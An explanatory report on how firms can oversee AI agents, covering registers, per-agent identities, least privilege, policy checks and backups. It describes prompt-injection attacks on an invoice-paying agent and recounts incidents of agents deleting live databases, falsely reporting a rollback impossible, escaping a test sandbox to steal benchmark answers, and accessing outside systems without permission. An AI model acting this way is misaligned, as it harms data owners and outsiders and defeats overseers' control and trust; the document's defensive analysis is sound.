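# Overseeing AI agents before scaling them: monitoring, staff training and accountability in firms

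## What is an AI agent, and what does overseeing one involve?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats these steps until it has finished a task. Firms use agents to write code, research questions, process documents and answer customers. Overseeing an agent means that people can see and judge what it does, and stop or correct it. An employee who reads over the output may be all the oversight a firm needs for one agent doing one small job. A firm with hundreds of agents that have passwords and can spend money up to a limit needs oversight software, staff who know how to use it, and a clear decision about who is responsible.

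### The loop and the parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), does not count a system without a loop as an agent, however good its model is. The loop lets an agent try one approach, detect that it failed and try another. The study uses words like "plan" as shorthand, meaning only that the model produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

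The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it as new text. The harness can also block an action or hold it until a person approves it. Tools are what the harness can operate for the model, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. Memory is whatever the agent stores between steps or tasks, such as a note that a certain supplier always bills late. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent may use and what it may do with them.

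For oversight, the split between model and harness matters most. A model can only output a request to pay a bill, and the harness, which is ordinary software, then either carries out the request or does not. Every loop therefore has a place where a firm can put a check that works even when the model's output is wrong. Whether the firm can add that check depends on who controls the harness. The organisation that puts an agent to work, whether it built or bought the agent, is called the deployer. A deployer that rents an agent may be able to change only the settings that the supplier offers.

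### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A packaging company emails an invoice for 2,200 cartons at £1.90 each, £4,180 in total.

1. The harness receives the email and passes its text to the model, along with the firm's standing instructions. Before that happens, a simple filter can check the sender's address and hold anything from a stranger.
2. The model writes a plan: find the purchase order, compare it with the invoice, pay. Nothing outside the system has changed yet. A monitor, which is software (often another model) that checks an agent's behaviour and can raise an alert or block an action, can examine the plan at this point. So can a person, though hardly anyone would for a bill of this size.
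3. The model requests the purchase order. The harness confirms that the agent has permission to read purchasing records, runs the search, and writes the request and the answer to a log.
4. The order was for 2,000 cartons, so the invoice is £380 higher than the firm expected. The model plans again and requests the warehouse record, which lists 2,200 cartons received. Now the job calls for some judgment. The agent could pay for what arrived, pay for what the firm ordered, or ask the buyer.
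5. The model requests a payment of £4,180. This is the last moment at which the firm can stop the agent without losing anything. A rule in the harness can refuse any payment more than 5% above the order (this one is 10% above). Or the harness can hold the request until someone in accounts agrees to it, which makes this step an approval checkpoint.
6. The money leaves. A clerk who goes through the bank statement at the end of the month can still notice the extra £380, but by then the firm has to ask for it back.

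Some of these checks take much more effort than others. Logging a search takes almost none, but holding a payment takes somebody's attention, so a firm has reason to save holds for steps it cannot easily undo.

Now suppose the invoice also contains a line, in white type on the white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A clerk would not see it, but the model receives it like any other text and may act on it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web searches create the same risk because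 they also expose the model to text written by strangers. In the invoice case, a rule that the agent may pay only accounts already in the supplier file would block payment to the new account, whatever the model's output.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot, a script and an employee

A chatbot could have read the same invoice and drafted a reply, but a person would then have decided whether to pay. That person was a safeguard nobody had to design. With an agent, the safeguard disappears unless the firm deliberately puts it back. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors make roughly the same distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use, and agents, which connect to other software and act.

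Firms have long used conventional software to pay invoices. It compares the bill with the order, and if the two do not match, it stops and puts the bill in a queue. A programmer wrote that rule in advance, and an auditor can read it. The invoice agent went on to the warehouse record because the model's output led it there, and slightly different wording in the email might have led it elsewhere. Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways language models are unreliable, along with fabricating answers and losing track of long tasks. The boundary between agents and conventional software is not exact, because chess engines and some rule-based systems also run in loops. But those systems each do one kind of task, while a firm can use the same language-model agent for invoices one day and contracts the next.

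Firms have always had to coordinate imperfect people, as Reid and colleagues point out, and several of the usual remedies also work for AI agents: giving each role only the access it needs, preventing the same party from both starting and approving a payment, and keeping an audit trail. But agents differ from employees in three ways. A firm can run many copies of an agent from one specification, and every copy has the same flaws. An agent works at machine speed, so a failure can spread before anyone can step in. An agent also bears no liability, and a firm cannot deter it with the prospect of dismissal or a lawsuit, so somebody else has to answer for what it does.

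Deciding who that is falls under governance, which is broader than oversight and covers the rules, roles and decisions by which an organisation runs its agents. Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that agents put under strain: oversight, authorisation, attribution and evaluation. Authorisation means making sure that an agent acts with a mandate from someone entitled to give it, for instance to spend up to £5,000 on packaging. Attribution means working out afterwards which agent or person caused an outcome, such as a supplier being paid twice. Evaluation means establishing that the agent is fit for the job, both when the firm switches it on and for as long as it runs.

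### From one agent to a hundred

Scaling can mean running more agents, giving them more authority, or letting them act on more people and systems. Firms often do all three at once, but each makes oversight harder in a different way.

If an invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day and a clerk spends three minutes approving each payment, the checking takes two hours a day, which is reasonable for a pilot. A hundred such agents would produce 4,000 requests a day, and checking them would take 200 hours, or the full-time work of 25 people. A firm that bought agents to save labour is unlikely to hire that many people. Without them, either the clerk will start approving payments without reading the requests or the firm will drop the check, and the firm will lose the safeguard it relied on in the pilot.

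A firm also learns little about rare mistakes from a pilot. If an agent sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, a pilot that covers 2,400 invoices over 60 working days has about a 79% chance of ending without this mistake. The firm would reasonably conclude that the agent does not make it. A hundred agents with the same error rate would send a payment to the wrong account every two and a half working days on average.

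Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the mistakes as independent. Copies of one agent tend to fail together. If a supplier redesigns its invoice, all hundred copies may mistake the tax number for the amount due on the same morning, which a hundred clerks would not. Agents can also affect one another, and a hundred agents make 4,950 possible pairs. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that firms rarely connect agents on purpose, but agents working for different people may still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

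Giving an agent more authority makes each failure more harmful, and that authority can grow gradually without anyone deciding that it should. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, who advise firms to keep agents to low-risk tasks, describe an imaginary procurement agent similar to the one above. To reduce friction, the firm gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can do everything the agent could, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action in them. The risk came from how much one agent could do and how many others depended on it, even though the firm never added a second agent of the same kind.

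When an agent has wider reach, its mistakes affect more people and more strangers can feed text to the model. Firms seem to know this. In consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups, Reid and colleagues found two common arrangements. Agents used inside the firm get a fair amount of freedom, because staff can review their output or, if it is code, a program can test it. Agents that face customers get narrow jobs, such as pulling figures out of submitted documents or answering queries from a fixed handbook. So firms that widen an agent's reach tend to cut its authority. This evidence comes from conversations with a selection of companies, not a survey, but it fits firms' incentives, because a bad answer to a customer can bring in a regulator, which is worse than losing an afternoon to a bad internal draft.

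### What agents can do now, and how many firms use them

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It finds out how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also estimates that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months.

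The 27 hours measure how long the work would take a person, not how long it takes the agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average, and the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, an older model, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This breakdown is more useful to a deployer than the average because it shows that some jobs of a given length are safe to hand over and others never work, and the firm has to find out which are which.

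Software is also a favourable case, because a program can check the result and errors surface quickly. METR found weaker results on some tasks that depend more on judgment. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An invoice agent does both kinds of work. A program can check that 2,200 times £1.90 comes to £4,180, but deciding whether the firm should accept 200 cartons it never ordered depends more on judgment.

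It is harder to establish how many firms use agents, because most official surveys cover AI in general. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, included agents in its *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 British businesses conducted between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety. Those figures are old for this field, and the use of AI of all kinds has grown since. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, but only a tenth of the users described their use as extensive. In the United States, Willison (2026) charted Census Bureau figures up to October 2026 in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI.

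Those later figures give at best a rough upper limit on the use of agents, and even that limit is probably too low. The ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that reported using it, so some staff are probably using tools that their employer has not counted. Larger businesses were also much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. Suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, as Reid and colleagues describe, which puts agents in front of non-technical staff by default and can make a firm a deployer without it having decided to become one.

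### Software, people and responsibility

To oversee agents in any number, a firm needs technical measures, trained people and assigned responsibility. The technical measures include a register that lists every agent, limits on what each may do, logs, monitors and approval checkpoints. Staff need to know both the work and the agent well enough to notice when something is wrong, and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Assigned responsibility means that each agent has an owner, a named person who answers for its purpose, access and results.

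Monitoring, staff training and accountability are of little use without one another. Suppose the wholesaler's agent begins to overpay one supplier every week. The log contains every payment, but the overpayments will continue if nobody reads it. A clerk who reads it may notice the pattern but do nothing, because she does not know whether she is allowed to switch the agent off or whom to call. And if the firm has named an owner for the agent but given him no access to the log, he will not learn of the overpayments until the auditors find them.

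## What has gone wrong when agents had too much access and too little oversight?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its task did not involve the live system. The case is unusually well documented because the founder and the hosting company both published long accounts, though these disagree on two important points.

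### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS relied on three suppliers. Cursor makes the coding agent, Anthropic makes Claude Opus 4.6, the model the agent was running, and Railway rents out the servers where PocketOS kept its data. Press reports have muddled them: Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a story for ABC News, describes Cursor as Railway's product, though it is a separate company. The founder told the story himself on X the day after the deletion. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it went like this:

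1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk at Railway.
3. For that it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give orders to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
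4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.
5. The backups were in the same volume, so they went too. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib reports that Crane and Cooper both say the restoration came 30 minutes after Cooper stepped in, although Crane's original post already quotes a reply from Cooper. Crane had been waiting roughly 30 hours when he wrote that post, and some reports give this figure as the length of the outage.

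Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which disputes Crane's account of the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. They may both be right, because the narrower tokens he describes for a firm's own scripts limit where a token works, and he mentions none that can edit domains but not delete disks. A token restricted to the live project might still have been enough to delete the live database.

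Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane did not know about those copies, and on Saturday Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and he emphasized its answer, which listed the rules it had broken. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, a short news item, recommends treating those parts of the story with skepticism. That seems right, because a language model generates an explanation of its conduct the same way it generates any other text, and the result is not a record of what led to the command. But one part of the answer can be checked. It quotes a standing instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asks for them, and Crane confirms that this matches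 Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules. The instruction mentions commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, so one could argue about whether it covered a request to Railway. Either way, it was only text in the model's input, and neither the harness nor Railway enforced it.

A person might have stopped the command if the harness had shown it to them before running it. In *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a forum thread about a different case, Cursor's support staff explain that the tool's file-deletion protection does not cover shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These commands run without confirmation if the user has turned on the Auto-Run setting. The PocketOS agent used a shell command, but Crane does not say whether he had Auto-Run on.

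Railway made most of the changes that followed. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway extended that delay to deletion commands sent by software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Crane told ABC News that he had thought the company was protected and that he would keep using AI every day.

### Deletions elsewhere

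DataTalks.Club, an online community for machine-learning engineers, had a similar accident a few weeks earlier. Its operator, Alexey Grigorev, was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to move a website onto the same infrastructure as another one. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases and keeps a file listing everything it manages. According to TheBlaze, Grigorev noticed that this file was missing and uploaded it, expecting the agent to use it to fix the problem. Instead, the agent deleted everything on the list. The losses included 2.5 years of data and the backups, according to *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Grigorev said he had relied too much on the agent. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, he had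 also failed to restrict the agent's permissions on the live system.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a database belonging to its user Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze. According to Vanlightly's blog post on repairing the damage after AI goes wrong, the agent then reported that the data was gone for good and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would be impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. So the person in charge of a recovery needs to know how to check the state of the system directly, and to do so.

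The same thing can happen to people who aren't writing software. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and publicised the episode as a warning. Even a task as seemingly harmless as renumbering pages requires an agent to have permission to change files, and on most computers that permission also lets it delete them.

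### When the damage is outside the firm

In the summer of 2026 the large AI companies disclosed cases in which their own agents had harmed other organisations, several of which are listed in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In July OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which had gone undetected for months. OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking exercise, so a break-in was more likely than it would be with an agent that pays invoices. Still, these companies know more about their models than any customer does, and they failed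 to contain them. California has since sued OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

Smaller unrequested actions can also affect people outside the firm. Meta employees told the company that its personal agent, Muse, had made an unauthorised booking and opened private apps (PYMNTS, *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking*, 2026). A restaurant or hotel that receives such a booking cannot tell that nobody wanted it.

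The table lists the measures that would probably have helped most in each case. These judgments are based on the published accounts, and a full investigation might change some of them.

| Incident | What could have prevented it | What limited the harm, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token unable to delete volumes, or a person's approval of the command | Railway's off-site copies did; recent backups under PocketOS's own control would have been faster |
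| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | No power to delete live servers, or approval of the list of deletions | Backups that Terraform could not remove |
| Replit, July 2025 | Read-only access during the freeze | The rollback did |
| Law professor, November 2026 | Letting the agent work on a copy of the folder | Dropbox did |
| Anthropic's models, disclosed July 2026 | No route from the model to outside systems | Monitoring that raised an alert at the time |

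Crane, Grigorev, Lemkin and Baude all knew the agent was theirs, so none of the four deletions seems to have happened because the agent lacked an owner. At least Crane acted within minutes, but he did not know what his token could do. Naming an owner would have helped PocketOS only if the owner's job had included finding that out. Ownership probably matters more in a large firm, where the person who created a token may have left years ago.

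### Backups that an agent cannot delete

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had backups, but the agent's command deleted them along with the originals. Backups usually protect against a broken disk or a fire, for which a copy on another disk or in another building is enough. But an agent can delete a copy anywhere if it has a password that works there. So at least one copy has to sit behind a login that the agent does not have and cannot find. The second condition is easy to overlook, as when Crane left a token he had not given the agent in a file that it could read.

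The more often a firm backs up its data, the less it can lose. With a nightly backup, the wholesaler from the previous section would lose at most a day of invoices, and its staff could probably re-enter them from email. PocketOS, whose backup was three months old, faced weeks of reconciling customer records.

A delay before deletion, such as Railway's 48 hours, is easy to provide and catches many accidents if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes the wrong volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay runs out at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. After the PocketOS affair, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a command inside the database had wiped its contents. The new safeguard did not apply because the volume was still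 there. The customer was told on Railway's forum that Railway could do nothing without the customer's own backups.

The supplier's emergency copies are also an unreliable backup plan. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee said that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back after the same command, and publicity may have helped.

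Backups cannot undo every kind of harm. Restoring a database does not recover money an agent has paid to a stranger or make a leaked customer list secret again. If an agent has been entering wrong figures for two months, the nightly backups from that period will contain them too, so the firm has to work out which copy is still clean before restoring it.

### An agent that probably was not there

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) repeated the claim under a headline that presented it as fact, but also included the first response from the broadcaster, TV4, which confirmed a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing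 about any AI. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) covered the story in English a day later.

TV4 then gave a different explanation, blaming human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*). Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, adds that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the show had to be edited again, and the premiere moved from November to 2027. TV4 has a reputation to protect, so its account does not settle the matter entirely. But a named executive citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. A person most likely deleted the show, though a working backup would have saved it whether a person or an AI was responsible.

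Reports of real incidents also contain errors, which carry over into any statistics based on them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, records significant data loss, but Crane and Railway both say that Railway recovered the data.

### Counting incidents

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera, is the most ambitious count so far. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports from between September 2023 and May 2026, drawing on incident databases, the security press and online forums. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. Deletion was the most common type of damage, with 65 cases.

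Cyera has a commercial interest in a high count. Two months later it was promoting a product called Agent Guardian in a series of blog posts, including *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). The count also has problems. The three main categories add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. The count includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which have little to do with office agents. Halamish and Tokarev also state that PocketOS lost some data permanently. The count is good enough to show that the PocketOS incident was not a freak event, and it is plausible that deletion is the largest category, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

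Even a complete count of public reports would include only the incidents people chose to publish. A founder who loses a database in nine seconds has a story that millions will read, while a bank has good reason to keep quiet about a similar loss. Minor cases also go unnoticed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to look into a connection error, deleted the database and the disk holding its backups. Nobody replied, and the user marked the post as solved. No one has verified the story, and it seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that this agent submits every destructive step for review. The user may have approved the deletion without reading the request, the safeguard may have failed, or the report may rest on a misunderstanding.

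Nobody has counted the tasks that went well, either, so the failure rate is unknown. If firms' agents completed a million tasks in the period that Halamish and Tokarev studied, 188 failures would be about one in 5,300. If they completed a billion, it would be one in 5.3 million. The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. But if the use of agents grew faster than the number of accidents, the accident rate per task fell. A firm can work out the rate for its own agents if it records every task they do, not only the failures.

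## How does a firm keep track of its agents and limit what each may do?

A firm keeps track of its agents in an agent register, which lists every agent in use with its purpose, owner, permissions and review date. To enforce the permissions, the firm gives each agent its own account and checks the agent's requests before they reach the systems that carry them out. A register alone would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the founder thought of the token used to delete it as a tool for editing web domains and would probably have registered it that way.

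### An entry in the register

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a proposal for small and medium-sized companies, suggest a one-page charter for each agent. It states the agent's purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. Most of that can go straight into the register. Suppose the wholesaler with the invoice agent adds another agent, which refunds customers for damaged goods. Its entry might look like this:

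| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | refunds-01, up to five copies at a time |
| Purpose | Refund customers for goods that arrived damaged or never arrived |
| Owner | Priya Nair, head of customer service |
| Technical contact | Tom Reilly, IT |
| Model and version | Helpdesk supplier's model, version 5.1, tested 9 November 2026 |
| Tools | Order search, delivery search, refund request, email to the customer who complained |
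| Data | Names, addresses, order history; no card numbers |
| Permissions | Up to £200 per order, to the original payment method only; £3,000 a day for all copies together |
| Not allowed | Changing customer records; passing on the power to refund |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, unless the owner renews |
| How to stop it | Disable the account refunds-01; IT duty phone, day and night |

The register records the model version because a supplier can replace the model overnight, and the firm's tests of the old one may not hold for the new one. The expiry date works best if the account stops working that day unless Nair renews it, since people ignore reminders. Whoever fills in the permissions should copy them from the system that enforces them, because if Reilly writes down what he meant to allow, the register will be wrong wherever he made a mistake.

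### Finding unregistered agents and retiring old ones

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise firms to regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any unregistered agent or key. Denying access is the stronger protection because it keeps even undiscovered agents out of the order database.

To find unregistered agents, a firm can list every key and account its systems have issued and ask who uses each one. This can take a long time. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the number of machine accounts in firms at more than 80 for every human one, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite an analysis that found 144. Both counts include accounts used by ordinary software as well as by agents. A firm can also search its computers. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that its security tools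 would detect OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on Windows devices and let administrators block the common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to cover the coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code later. A firm can also check expense claims for agent subscriptions, since somebody usually pays for them.

None of these searches will reliably catch an employee who gives her work password to an agent on an outside website, because the firm's systems record only her normal login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST about agents and old security mistakes, describes this as a common pattern. Unregistered agents are also hard to count by surveying firms, since managers cannot report agents they do not know about. The ONS found that far more workers than businesses report using AI, which is an indirect hint that there are many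 unregistered agents. A firm that takes six weeks to approve an agent will probably have more unregistered ones than a firm that takes a day.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that go on following old orders after whoever issued them has turned to other things. To retire an old agent, the firm cancels its scheduled runs, disables its account, revokes any keys it used and checks whether another agent or a spreadsheet depends on its output. The firm should keep the register entry and the logs, because a customer may complain months later. But in Microsoft's admin centre, deleting an agent permanently removes it from the inventory along with its files, so an administrator who may need to investigate should block the agent first and delete it later.

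### Whose name is in the log

Suppose Megan Evans, a clerk at a wholesaler, gives an agent a customer's complaint, and the customer receives the same £86.40 refund twice. What the wholesaler can find out about the cause depends on how the agent logged in.

| How the agent logs in | What the payment log shows | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| With the clerk's login | M. Evans refunded £86.40 | Change Evans's password, which locks her out too |
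| With a key that six programs share | Helpdesk key refunded £86.40 | Cancel the key, which stops all six |
| With its own identity | refunds-01, copy 3, for M. Evans, refunded £86.40 | Disable refunds-01 |

If the agent uses Evans's login, her manager may blame her for a refund she knew nothing about, or she could blame the agent for one she made herself. A record that shows who did something, in a way that person cannot later deny, prevents both problems. Security specialists call this non-repudiation, and NIST singles out financial transactions and health records as areas that depend on it.

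A shared key does not identify its user, because it works for any person or program that has a copy. NIST adds that firms often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, much as Crane left his token in a file.

Giving each agent its own identity, meaning an account with a unique identifier and permissions that the firm can change without affecting anybody else, solves most of the problem. If several copies of an agent run at once, each copy also needs its own number. Otherwise the firm will know that the agent refunds-01 paid twice, but not whether one copy repeated itself or two copies handled the same complaint. An identity only establishes which agent made a request. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, a correctly identified agent can still go beyond its job, for example after a prompt injection.

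Most firms do not yet seem to track and limit each agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Koch and Wellbrock report that 68% of organisations surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, could not clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did. These figures are second-hand, and I would treat them as approximate, but they are consistent with each other.

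### Acting for somebody else

The last log line in the table names both Evans and the agent, because the agent was working for her. Many firms already have the means to record both names in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. In the variant that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent presents its own credential and Evans's token to a server. The server then issues a new token that lists the two names in separate fields, so the payment system can check both.

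A firm needs to check the permissions of both the agent and the person asking, because they may differ. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors imagine an agent that installs security patches and has broad access to the company's devices. Somebody outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. It is safer to let an agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. If Evans may refund up to £500 and the agent up to £200, the agent can refund up to £200 for her. It can refund nothing for a warehouse trainee who may not issue refunds.

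Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose refunds-01 creates a sub-agent to examine photographs of broken goods. The sub-agent needs to read the photographs from one complaint but does not need permission to issue refunds. Each handoff may narrow the permissions but should never widen them. The firm should record which agent handed the work over, which agent received it, which person started the chain, what the task was, which permissions came with it and when they expire. Without that record, somebody could disable refunds-01 and leave its sub-agents running.

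Longer chains are harder to control. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every system along a chain trace the authority back to a person. No widely used token format records the whole chain, and different systems describe permissions in different terms, so software cannot always check whether a handoff widened an agent's permissions. For now, a firm is safest if it keeps chains short and within systems it controls.

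### One refund, step by step

Evans gives refunds-01 a complaint from a café about order 7731, a box of jars that arrived broken. The jars cost £86.40.

1. The agent finds the order and the delivery record and requests a refund of £86.40. The harness passes the request to a policy check, a separate program with rules that the model cannot edit. The program receives the order number and the amount, not the café's email, so hidden instructions in the email cannot reach it.
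2. The program tests identity: the request comes from refunds-01, and its register entry has not expired.
3. It tests the task: there is an open complaint about order 7731, and Evans assigned it to this agent.
4. It tests the amount: £86.40 is below the £200 limit, is no more than the café paid, and brings the day's refunds to £1,312.40, below the £3,000 limit.
5. It tests the context: nobody has refunded this order before, and the money will go back to the card that paid for it.
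6. The program issues a credential that permits one refund of £86.40 on order 7731 within the next two minutes.
7. The payment system checks the credential, sends the money and writes the credential's number in the log.
8. The credential expires. If the next email tricks the agent into requesting £150 for a stranger, it has to go through the policy check again, and the request fails because no complaint matches it.

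When a request fails a test, the program can refuse it or send it to a person. A £260 refund for a real complaint would reasonably go to Evans.

Security specialists call this just-in-time access. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend that agents hold no access between tasks. A firm can go further and keep the credential in a vault, a program that makes the payment call for the agent, so that an attacker can't steal it from the agent.

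Checking every request matters because circumstances change after an agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the firm checks only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, the agent keeps using its old permissions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The policy check cannot verify that the jars were broken, so a customer who lies convincingly will still get the money. It can also approve each step in a series that nobody would have approved as a whole, a problem that Kurtz and Krawiecka raise for agents in general. For example, fifteen refunds of £199 to one customer come to £2,985 and stay within both of the wholesaler's limits. A further rule could cap refunds per customer.

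### Spending limits, sandboxes and stopping an agent

The refund credential is a strict case of least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task requires. The rule applies to reading data as well as making payments. As one example of excessive access, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors cite a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

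A spending limit caps the loss when other checks fail. If the wholesaler limits an agent to £3,000 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed over a weekend costs at most £6,000. If the firm later runs a hundred agents with the same limit, that weekend could cost £600,000, so it also needs a limit on their combined spending. A rate limit caps the number of actions per minute or hour, which slows down an agent stuck in a loop and gives people time to notice.

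Nobody can list in advance every command that an agent may run when it writes and runs code, so the firm can instead put the agent in a sandbox with a copy of the files it needs, no passwords to live systems and little or no network access. The agent can then delete everything in the sandbox without harming the business.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that an agent may disregard its standing instructions while pursuing a goal. Such behaviour can be rare enough to escape notice. Anthropic found its models' break-ins at other organisations by scanning roughly 141,000 test transcripts, and its count has since risen from three to four, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A limit in the payment system does not depend on the model following instructions, and it stays the same whichever model the supplier installs.

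External limits can fail too, as when OpenAI's test agents got past their network restrictions in 2026. NIST warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential. Limiting an agent therefore includes removing old passwords and keys from files.

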